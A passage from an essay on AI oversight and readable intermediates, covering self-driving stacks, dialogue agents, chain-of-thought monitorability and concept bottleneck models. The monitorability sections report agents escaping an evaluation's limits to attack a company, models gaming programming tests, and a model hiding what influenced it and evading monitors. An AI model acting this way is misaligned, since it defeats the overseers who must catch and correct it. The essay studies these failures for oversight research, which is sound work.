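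The interfaces are also hard to define. He described one scene in which chickens want to cross the road and another in which geese are content to stay put. A perception program that reports "birds, stationary" in both cases omits what the planner needs. Someone could add a field for the birds' intentions, but the next scene would need another.

He also argued that a single network scales well because it takes the same amount of time for every decision and improves with more data, and he linked this to the bitter lesson. He said Tesla's cars together record the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day.

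These are good reasons to learn the puddle decision from data, but they are less convincing for stop signs. The law on stop signs is short and exact, so it was easy to code. Nearly all drivers in Tesla's own data break it, so the network learned the wrong behaviour from them. Tesla could in principle keep hand-written rules for the few requirements this clear and let a network handle the rest, which is roughly what Waymo says it does.

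### How Tesla debugs the network

Elluswamy estimated the size of the problem. Seven cameras record 36 frames a second at five million pixels per frame, and the network looks at the last 30 seconds. If it treats each patch of 5 × 5 pixels as one unit of input, or token, the cameras alone supply:

$$\frac{7 \times 36 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times 30}{25} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion tokens}$$

He put the total, including maps, sound and the car's own motion, at about two billion. The network reduces these inputs to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration. He warned that the network could easily learn a coincidence instead of a cause.

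He accepted that such a network is hard to debug, but said this is not a major issue in practice because the network can also produce intermediate outputs that people can read. One is a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which takes about 220 milliseconds and includes moving objects. Another is a plain-language explanation, a small form of which already runs in version 14 of the software.

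The main question for oversight is whether the driving depends on these outputs, and Elluswamy's post leaves it open. He wrote that the intermediate tokens can, depending on the situation, also serve as reasoning tokens. If the network works out its next command from those tokens, changing one could change the driving. The reconstruction looks more like MuZero's decoder. Tesla can train it together with the driving network, so it probably reflects some of what the network has detected, but the car may not need it to drive. Tesla could settle this by deleting a pedestrian from the reconstruction and checking whether the car still brakes, but it has not published such a test.

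Tesla also tests new versions of its driving network in a simulator that is itself a neural network. Given the current scene and the car's next action, the simulator generates what all the cameras would record. Engineers can replay a real incident with a new version, or make another car cut in suddenly. This is valuable because a recording alone cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier.

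But the simulator is a learned world model, trained on the same data as the driving network. He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was least accurate for the actions its policy was least likely to choose. If Tesla's simulator has the same weakness, it will be least reliable for the rare and badly handled situations that engineers most want to replay. Tesla could check this by comparing simulated outcomes with real ones, and it has more data for this than almost anyone.

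When Tesla seeks approval, it relies heavily on results. Tesla's *Article 39* sets out its evidence for exemptions under a European regulation that lets authorities approve new technology that existing rules don't cover. According to Tesla, cars using FSD had 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes than manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. A difference this large is hard to dismiss, although the two groups may have changed lanes in different conditions. But it is evidence about how often something goes wrong, and a regulator who objects to one kind of lane change would still have no number in the software to discuss.

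### Waymo's readable layer

Waymo also trains its system end to end, but requires the network to produce some outputs that people can read. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three learned parts. A *sensor fusion encoder* reacts quickly and combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A *vision-language model*, based on Google's Gemini, is slower and interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can suggest turning round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. A *world decoder* uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

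The parts of Waymo's system communicate through *embeddings*, lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. The system also produces a readable description of objects, their attributes, and elements of the road such as lanes. Waymo uses this description to check the car's plans while it drives, to run simulations, and to grade the driving.

Waymo's Drago Anguelov, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not how they build it, so error signals can flow through a network that still has separate parts. Understanding AI argues that the companies exaggerate their differences, and that without the fast encoder, Waymo's system would look much like those of Tesla and Wayve, a British company that also promotes end-to-end driving. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which little is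 known.

The important difference for oversight is how much the readable list of objects affects the path. The path generator can use the embeddings, so an object missing from the list may still influence the path, and an object on the list may not. Waymo hasn't reported how much the path would change if someone edited the list, so the list could have little effect on the path.

A separate *validation layer* then checks every path that the network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, calls it a "hard backstop" for paths that would break a limit or risk a collision. If the layer relies on the object list, as the earlier description suggests, then adding a pedestrian to the list could block a path, even if the network were free to ignore the list when proposing it.

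This layer is a runtime check like the shields in control software, but Waymo calls it AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A proof about a warehouse cart works because the cart's shield is a few lines of arithmetic. If part of the shield is a network, an auditor can read the limits but may not be able to read how the network judges whether a path violates them. Some learning is probably unavoidable, since whether a path "risks a collision" depends on what other drivers will do, and no formula predicts that well.

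Waymo also calls the layer independent, but in its earlier description the world decoder produces both the path and "signals for trajectory validation". If the network that proposes a path also supplies information for checking it, one mistake can affect both. Waymo's separate sensors reduce this risk, because lidar can detect a person in the dark whom a camera misses. The Critic, which evaluates the driving, raises a similar concern. Waymo says that without a good critic the driver would be grading its own homework, yet it builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model.

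The readable outputs still make testing easier. Engineers who know which objects were in a scene can check whether the encoder found them all without judging the driving.

General Motors' *Compound AI* proposes a similar design. It keeps end-to-end training but adds constraints from basic physics and the rules of the road, along with decoders that produce maps and tracks of moving objects for people to read. GM expects this structure to improve worst-case performance and reduce the data needed. If so, a company with less driving data than Tesla would gain capability by adding it.

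### Waymo's claim about safety

In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He said that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't start over when that happens.

Waymo is well placed to judge end-to-end driving because its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a person at the wheel, and it had built an end-to-end research model, EMMA, which turned camera images into paths. Waymo's researchers found that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computation for use on the road, according to Understanding AI. But EMMA dates from 2024, and the weaknesses of one early model don't prove that the approach can't work.

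Waymo also has an obvious interest in the claim. As Axios points out, Waymo wants the industry and its regulators to adopt the standards that its head start makes easiest for it to meet. Neither the interview nor the accompanying blog post gives figures for the end-to-end systems Waymo tried, the safety bar, or how far the systems fell short of it.

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence that the whole system works, but it can't show how much the readable outputs or the validation layer contribute, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps. Those differences also confound a comparison with Tesla, and most of Tesla's miles have had a driver supervising. To isolate the validation layer's effect, Waymo would have to run the same network with and without it, which it could do in simulation.

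### Modules that engineers can switch off

Academic researchers have come closer to a controlled comparison, though with much smaller systems. In 2024 Xinshuo Weng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA studied how readable modules should connect to a planner. An earlier design, UniAD, ran the modules in a chain, with planning after tracking, mapping and prediction. Weng's team rearranged the connections to create PARA-Drive, in which all the modules work in parallel from one shared representation of the scene. One module draws the map, another predicts how road users will move, a third predicts which areas they will occupy, and the planner produces a path.

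PARA-Drive planned at least as well as the chained designs and ran nearly three times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from switching off the readable modules while the car drives, which is possible because the planner doesn't use their outputs.

This makes the intermediate outputs side readouts. They help during training, since a shared representation used to produce both a map and a prediction will contain information about lanes and other cars. The result also suggests why engineers stop making the planner depend on these outputs. If the planner does just as well without waiting for them, making it wait adds delay without improving its benchmark results. Engineers could make the outputs binding again by adding a check that rejects any path through an area predicted to be occupied.

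The evidence about performance is weaker than it looks, because the main tests were *open-loop*. In an open-loop test, the program proposes a path based on a recording of a human driving, and researchers measure how far that path is from the one the driver took. The program doesn't control the car, so the test doesn't show what its mistakes would lead to. Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that, on the data set these studies commonly used, a planner could score well from little more than the car's own recent motion, because a car that has been going straight at 30 mph will usually continue to do so.

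### Hand-written planners on nuPlan

*Closed-loop* tests let the program drive in a simulator, so a small error can grow into a large one. The nuPlan benchmark offers both open-loop and closed-loop tests, based on real city driving. It gives every planner a map and the positions of the other road users, so it tests planning alone. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan to compare learned planners with a hand-written one, PDM-Closed.

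The simple hand-written planner finds the centre line of the lane and combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to generate 15 candidate plans. It simulates each one for a few seconds, scores it for collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the best. An engineer can read all 15 candidates and see why the planner chose the one it did. A second planner, PDM-Open, is a small network trained to imitate human paths. A hybrid combines the two, with the network adjusting only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. All scores are out of 100.

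| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars replay a recording | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

Dauner and colleagues found that the planner that best predicted what a person would do drove badly, and that the planner that drove well was poor at predicting people. They concluded that imitating a human path and driving safely are different tasks. The hybrid did well on both, and a version of it won the 2023 nuPlan competition. On this evidence, choosing a readable planner improved capability in 2023.

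The benchmark favoured the hand-written planner because the planner's scoring rules resemble those nuPlan uses to grade driving, and because much of the driving in the test was routine.

Learned planners have since nearly caught up on the standard test. In 2025 Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues trained one by trial and error in simulation instead of by imitation. It scored 91.3 against replayed traffic and 90.6 against traffic that reacts, just behind PDM-Closed, and took much less time per decision.

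Yinan Zheng and colleagues, also in 2025, tested a diffusion-based planner on a set of harder scenarios. It scored 76 against replayed traffic, compared with 65 for the hand-written planner PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed still led by 75 to 69 when the traffic reacted to the car. The researchers then generated variations of the diffusion planner's path and used hand-written scoring rules to choose among them. This combination scored 79 against replayed traffic and 82 against reactive traffic, better than either planner alone.

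In these tests, a learned planner did best when its proposals had to pass through human-readable rules. This somewhat supports Waymo's and GM's designs, and is better evidence than either company has published. But nuPlan gives those rules a correct list of every car and pedestrian nearby, which no car has on a real road.

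## Language models: hand-built workflows and written reasoning

A self-driving car with a modular stack keeps a list of the objects around it. Programs that took bookings by conversation used to keep a similar list of what the customer had asked for. A language model can now handle the whole conversation without anyone defining such a list. Developers lost several ways to oversee the system as a result, but they also gained one, largely by accident. Models turned out to solve harder problems when they wrote out their reasoning first, and developers could read that reasoning.

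### A booking request in an older dialogue system

*Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of dialogue systems, describes four typical modules. Language understanding works out what the customer wants, and a state tracker keeps a record of it. The *policy* chooses the next action, and language generation turns that action into a sentence. People decided in advance which facts the record could hold and gave each one a named *slot*. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains that, on every turn, the tracker searches the conversation so far for a value for each slot on this preset list.

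Suppose a customer phones to ask for a cheap Italian restaurant in the west of town, for four people at seven o'clock.

| Module | Output | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | cuisine = Italian, price = cheap, area = west, people = 4, time = 19:00 | Compare the values with the recording |
| State tracker | area: west 80%, east 20%; day: empty | See how sure the system is, or correct a value |
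| Policy | request(day) | Forbid an action, or test the choice against a rule |
| Generation | "Which day would you like?" | Approve the wording in advance |

The tracker stores probabilities because speech recognition makes mistakes. *AgentGraph* (2019) describes a design in which the most likely value for each slot becomes a filter in the database search. The search therefore depends on the tracker's record, and if an operator changes "west" to "east" in that record, the system searches the east side of town instead.

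The policy chooses from a short list of actions, so people can limit what it does and check that the limit holds. Suppose the system may book only after the customer has confirmed all six slots. If each slot can be empty, filled or confirmed, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and a program can check that booking is possible in only one of them. Developers can enforce this rule by taking "book" off the list in the other 728, even if the policy is a neural network.

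The slots also limited what information the system could use. If the customer added that her father uses a wheelchair and dislikes noise, a system without slots for those facts would ignore them. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy made the same complaint about perception programs that report only "birds, stationary".

### The same request in a language model

Researchers were already building dialogue systems without this pipeline when *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) appeared. In a current system, the developer gives a language model the conversation, plain-language instructions, and a description of the functions it can call. The model answers the customer or produces a call such as search(cuisine="Italian", price="cheap", area="west"). It can ask the restaurant about wheelchair access even though nobody created a slot for it.

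The conversation is now the only record. If the model searches the east, the log contains the wrong value but doesn't show whether the model misread the request or confused two places later. The developer can have the model summarise the request after every turn, but unless the search takes its values from that summary, the two can differ. The rule about confirmation becomes a sentence in the instructions, which the model will usually follow. Nobody can check that it always does, because the input can be any conversation.

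The function call still has named fields, which preserve part of the slot list. The booking function is also ordinary code, so it can require the customer to press a button confirming the details before it runs, whatever led the model to call it. This runtime check restores the old rule for bookings, but not for what the model tells the customer.

### From workflows to trained agents

An *agent* is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Developers of early language-model agents often wrote the order of steps by hand. One example is Agentless, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 to repair software. The language model first names the files likely to contain the bug, then the functions, then the lines. It writes several possible repairs, and ordinary code runs tests and selects one. In other workflows, a planner writes a numbered list of steps and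 an executor carries them out one at a time.

A developer can correct the list of files before the model writes any code, or approve a plan before the executor starts. The list and the plan are binding intermediates, because the next stage works from them. This structure did not hurt performance at first. Agentless solved 32% of the problems in a standard test, at about 70 cents each, and the open-source agents of the time that let the model choose its own steps solved fewer.

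Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to carry out whole tasks. The model chooses when to search, edit, test or start again, so it can recover from a wrong guess that would have made a fixed workflow fail. It may still write a plan, but it can abandon that plan without reporting the change.

The remaining points of oversight are where the model connects to other systems. Code can reject a tool call with a forbidden value, permissions determine which files and accounts the agent can reach, and a log records each call and its result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of a model released that September, the company monitors all of Astra's tool use. Inside the company, serious alerts page staff who can stop the work.

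Permissions work only if the agent cannot get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. Logs also give a clearer record of what an agent did than of why it did it. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal most highly destructive behaviour, but the actions of a model that deliberately did poor work on safety research could look like an honest failure.

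The text a model writes for itself is often the best available evidence of why it acted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said this text was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). OpenAI has said its system for monitoring such text would probably have caught the agents involved if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

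### Why models reason in writing

A language model produces one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In a *chain of thought*, it writes intermediate steps before giving its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that models do this mainly because it improves their performance. Nobody introduced it for oversight, and a summary of a talk by Tomek Korbak, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), attributes the text's readability to luck.

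Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from companies, universities and government, explain why the text can contain real information about a decision. In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers of the network until the model writes a token. The token then goes back in at the bottom. If a model has *L* layers and writes *n* tokens, its longest possible chain of steps is roughly:

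$$n \times L$$

If each layer can do one step per token, a model with 100 layers needs at least 50 tokens for a calculation that takes 5,000 steps in sequence. Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* of thinking out loud. Models also have a *propensity* to think out loud when they don't need to, but training could remove it.

On hard tasks, some of the model's work has to pass through the written reasoning. On easy tasks, the answer may not depend on it. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks the text may leave out the reasoning that matters most to an overseer, and nothing in the architecture requires the model to use words in their ordinary sense. Models mostly do so because they learned from human writing.

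Training can weaken this link if developers grade the reasoning as well as the result, because the model may then learn to write what the graders like. If they reward only the result, the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid what its first reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote while reasoning, mainly to protect that text from pressure to look good.

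An operator of the old booking system could read its whole record, but few people can read a language model's full written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long cybersecurity tasks.

### How faithful the text is

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful and a test for each. The reasoning may justify an answer the model had already reached, so researchers add something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may use the extra tokens but not their meaning, so researchers alter the text and check whether the answer changes. Or the exact wording may contain a hidden code,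 in which case paraphrasing the text should worsen performance.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used the first kind of test. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so the written reasoning was often an incomplete explanation of the answer. But a model can use such a hint without working anything out, so the test provides little evidence about tasks that require long reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a consistent result from the benchmark MonitorBench, where monitors did worse when a hint mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it.

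### How useful it is to a monitor

Unfaithful reasoning can still help a *monitor*, here a second model that looks for misbehaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that could also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

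Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broader set of tests. Some ask whether a monitor can tell that a change to the task, such as a hint, affected the answer. Others ask whether it can identify the steps the model took, or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears:

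$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI used these tests to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions. But monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, and monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra overall. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, although in some tests this was because of mistakes in judging Sol.

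Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. The gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer passages of similar length, but it remained in two groups of tests, one about health questions and one about destructive actions. In those tests, Astra gave plausible reasons that concealed what had influenced it.

Astra writes less reasoning partly because it can solve more without it. The UK AISI measured the length, in minutes, of the mathematics problems each model can solve 50% of the time without written reasoning. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure could be too high if similar problems had appeared in its training data. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases, though people could generally follow it.

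Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI told models to reason in a particular style, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) traced these trends to ordinary progress. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over their reasoning text. These two abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

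Developers may be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made reasoning more informative to monitors, even in models whose monitorability had declined. The paper does not establish how well the improvement survives further training.

### Reasoning without words

Developers could also remove the text altogether. In *latent reasoning*, a model works through intermediate steps as lists of numbers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains how Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this:

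1. The model reads the question and computes a hidden vector, *h*, a long list of numbers that would normally determine the next token.
2. With written reasoning, it would choose one token and discard everything else in *h*. Coconut skips this choice.
3. It feeds *h* back in as the next input, as if it were a word.
4. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

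If *e* is the next input and *E* looks up the vector for a token, the difference is:

$$\text{written:}\quad e_{t+1} = E(\text{token chosen from } h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{latent:}\quad e_{t+1} = h_t$$

If a model could either add two numbers or multiply them, a written step has to choose one, but a vector can keep both possibilities open. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves a related advantage, that latent reasoning can carry out parallel computations more efficiently. But the vectors have no inherent meaning in words, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out, so an overseer would have to interpret the network's internal activity, as with MuZero's hidden states.

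Hao and colleagues trained Coconut by replacing written reasoning steps with latent ones in stages. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared written and latent reasoning on three sets of problems.

| Problems | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, latent | Tokens or steps, written | Tokens or steps, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| Simple logic | 98.8% | 99.8% | 92.5 | 9.0 |
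| Logic that requires planning | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49.4 | 14.2 |

These comparisons did not use equal compute, since Coconut took between a tenth and a third as many steps. That makes its win on planning impressive, although the researchers designed those problems themselves. Its loss on arithmetic might have been smaller with more steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) questions whether the latent steps correspond to real reasoning.

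Later methods have narrowed the gap. CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into vectors, and with GPT-2 it roughly matched written reasoning on arithmetic. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a method that matched or beat written reasoning on questions that combine several facts and on tracking a changing situation. It was faster on every task. The method generates a short sequence for each thought before compressing it, which may leave something for people to read. None of these results shows that latent reasoning beats written reasoning in a large model given the same compute.

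### Astra and looped layers

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers more than once before it writes each token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so works much like a 44-layer model. Looping adds computation per token that isn't written out, but the model still writes out its reasoning. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra used the technique.

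Pachocki replied that the longest chain of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of the longest in GPT-4, a model from 2023. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes this as mostly reassuring, but also cites a rough estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can solve problems twice as long without written reasoning. On that estimate, doubling the number of layers would allow problems about six times as long, though repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, also worried that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops easily.

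Whether developers will want more loops depends on how efficiently looped models use computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a research summary that an AI model wrote and the essay's author largely did not check. According to that summary, adding parameters has usually worked better than adding loops for the same computing power. The largest looped model it covers, Loopie, reportedly overcame this disadvantage with only two loops.

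By late 2026, no frontier developer had confirmed replacing readable reasoning with latent reasoning in a deployed model, according to Davies and Bearman. Astra still writes reasoning that people can mostly follow, but less of its work now has to go through that text. OpenAI is confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes.

### Whether to rely on the text

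The main reasons to keep reasoning readable are practical. People can already use it to catch misbehaviour that other methods miss, and they can read it without first working out how to interpret a network's internals. Korbak and colleagues argue that even incomplete reasoning can provide a useful extra layer of safety. They also want developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture or deciding whether to release a model.

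The same paper warns of two problems with depending on written reasoning. A model could reason harmfully in its internal activity while writing harmless text, and some dangerous actions may require little reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) acknowledges that a developer who wants to use harmless written reasoning as proof of safety would also have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. Astra's results make that harder to show. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, written reasoning will very probably be inadequate for what developers now use it for.

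Both arguments are sound, because they concern different uses of the text. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, its overseers have good reason to stop it. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model won't cheat, and it gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing. Monitoring written reasoning is therefore worth keeping as an alarm, but developers should not loosen permissions or other limits on actions just because monitoring finds no warning signs.

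Keeping a model's reasoning in text takes time and compute, and a monitor needs additional compute to read it. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) puts the compute needed for OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20%. Protecting the text from supervision could also rule out useful training. Korbak and colleagues think that correcting a model's reasoning directly might make some models better aligned, and that this could justify a small loss of monitorability.

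### What developers have promised

OpenAI has committed not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Korbak, Carroll and Baker also promised that system cards, starting with the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking, would report how well models can control their reasoning. The first promise is getting harder to keep because, as Pachocki explains, models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

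OpenAI commits more broadly to keeping its models monitorable, which it says could be done by other methods, such as monitoring internal activity. It will not accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not published the limit.

Other developers have made narrower statements about access. Google DeepMind says it may show outside evaluators raw reasoning when a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic says it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture if they were highly relevant to risk. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from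 every relevant evaluation.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things: outside access to the reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much it helps to read the reasoning. At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has reported each of these, but none has reported all five, and their methods differ too much for direct comparison. Disclosure may not stop the decline in monitorability, since OpenAI reported Astra's reduced monitorability on the day it released the model.

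## Networks designed to be readable and what they cost

Language models' written reasoning is readable largely by luck. Some researchers instead design networks to have readable parts, either by making information pass through named concepts or by removing most of the connections. Whether this is worth doing depends largely on how much capability the network loses, which is hard to measure.

### Measuring the capability penalty

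To test fairly whether a readable structure hurts performance, developers train a system with and without it, using the same data and compute, and spend the same effort tuning each version. Equal tuning matters because engineers have spent years finding good settings for ordinary networks, so a new design that borrows those settings can look worse than it is. The test should also include unusual cases, because a network can do well on familiar ones by relying on a coincidental pattern that later stops holding.

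The MuZero networks with and without a decoder come close to this, and so do PARA-Drive with its readable modules switched off and Boltz-2 with and without steering. But their results are in different units, such as Elo points, running time and the share of molecules in the right place. For language models, compute is a more useful unit. Over a limited range, a model's loss in predicting text, *L*, falls with training compute roughly like this:

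$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

Here *C* is the compute, and researchers fit *a* and *b* to the results of several training runs. Suppose a readable network has the same *b* but a larger constant, *a′*. To match an ordinary network, it needs *m* times as much compute:

$$m = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

If the readable network's loss is 2% higher and *b* is 0.05, *m* is 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5. Making up even this small difference in loss takes about 50% more compute.

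The penalty can also change with scale. If the readable network has its own exponent, *b′*, the multiplier depends on *C*:

$$m(C) = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,b/b' - 1}$$

Let *C* be 1 for a small experiment in which the readable network's loss is 2% higher. As compute increases a thousandfold, the multiplier grows from 1.5 to 2.0 if *b′* is 0.048, but shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1 if *b′* is 0.052. The penalty could shrink because a fixed-size dictionary of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger network, or it could grow because the same dictionary might leave out more of what a larger network could learn.

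### Rudin's case for readable models

Some researchers doubt that readability has to carry a penalty. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model, which people could use instead if it always agreed with the black box. Where the two disagree, the explanation is wrong about what the black box is doing.

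*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the related point that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they don't know what they would have given up by using one. It argues that a black box is probably never necessary for a high-stakes decision. In a well-known example, a program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that use a defendant's age, sex and number of earlier offences to predict whether they will be arrested again. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use. A general reason to expect such results is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a simple one may be among them.

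This is a strong argument for trying a readable model first, but it doesn't show that every task has a good one. The inputs to the CORELS rules already have meanings, because people chose to record ages and offences. A pixel has no such meaning, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin takes examples from computer vision as well as criminal justice and healthcare, but success on such tasks is weak evidence about a language model that has to handle almost any subject.

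### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a general way to get named features out of pixels. Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn an end-to-end network into a *concept bottleneck model*. For a knee X-ray, it works like this:

1. A network takes the X-ray as input.
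2. It outputs ten numbers, one for each feature that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space.
3. A second, smaller network takes only those ten numbers and outputs a grade for how severe the arthritis is.
4. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she changes that number and the second network recalculates the grade.

In symbols, with *x* for the X-ray, *ĉ* for the predicted concepts and *ŷ* for the grade:

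$$\hat c = g(x) \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The second network, *f*, never receives the X-ray itself, so the concepts are a binding intermediate.

The researchers trained the two networks in three ways. In the *independent* version, *f* learns from concept values that people recorded. In the *sequential* version, it learns from the first network's predictions. In the *joint* version, both networks learn at once, and a weight, *λ*, determines how much the concepts count:

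$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the answer} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concepts}$$

They compared these with a standard network and with one that predicted the concepts as a side output. The second task was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
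| Concepts as a side readout | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

On the X-rays, the readable design did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. Radiologists define the grade in terms of these same features, so little else in the image matters. On the birds, even the joint version had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's. The network with a side readout did best, but changing one of its concepts would not change its answer.

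Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections with values that radiologists had recorded earlier, so they didn't test how well a doctor would work with the system. Corrections helped the independent version most. They slightly increased the error of a joint version that gave the concepts very little weight, because its values no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

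The bottleneck models did better than the standard network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. The researchers designed this test to expose reliance on the background, and they warn that other concepts or other changes might not give the same advantage. Even so, someone who tested only ordinary photographs would have concluded that the bottleneck just made the network worse.

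### Concept leakage

In *concept leakage*, a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a joint model outputs 0.91 for "black wings" for a photo of a crow and 0.97 for a photo of a raven. A person reads both numbers as "yes", but the second network can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Joint training encourages leakage because the hidden signal improves the answers. A person who changed either number to 1 would unknowingly erase that signal.

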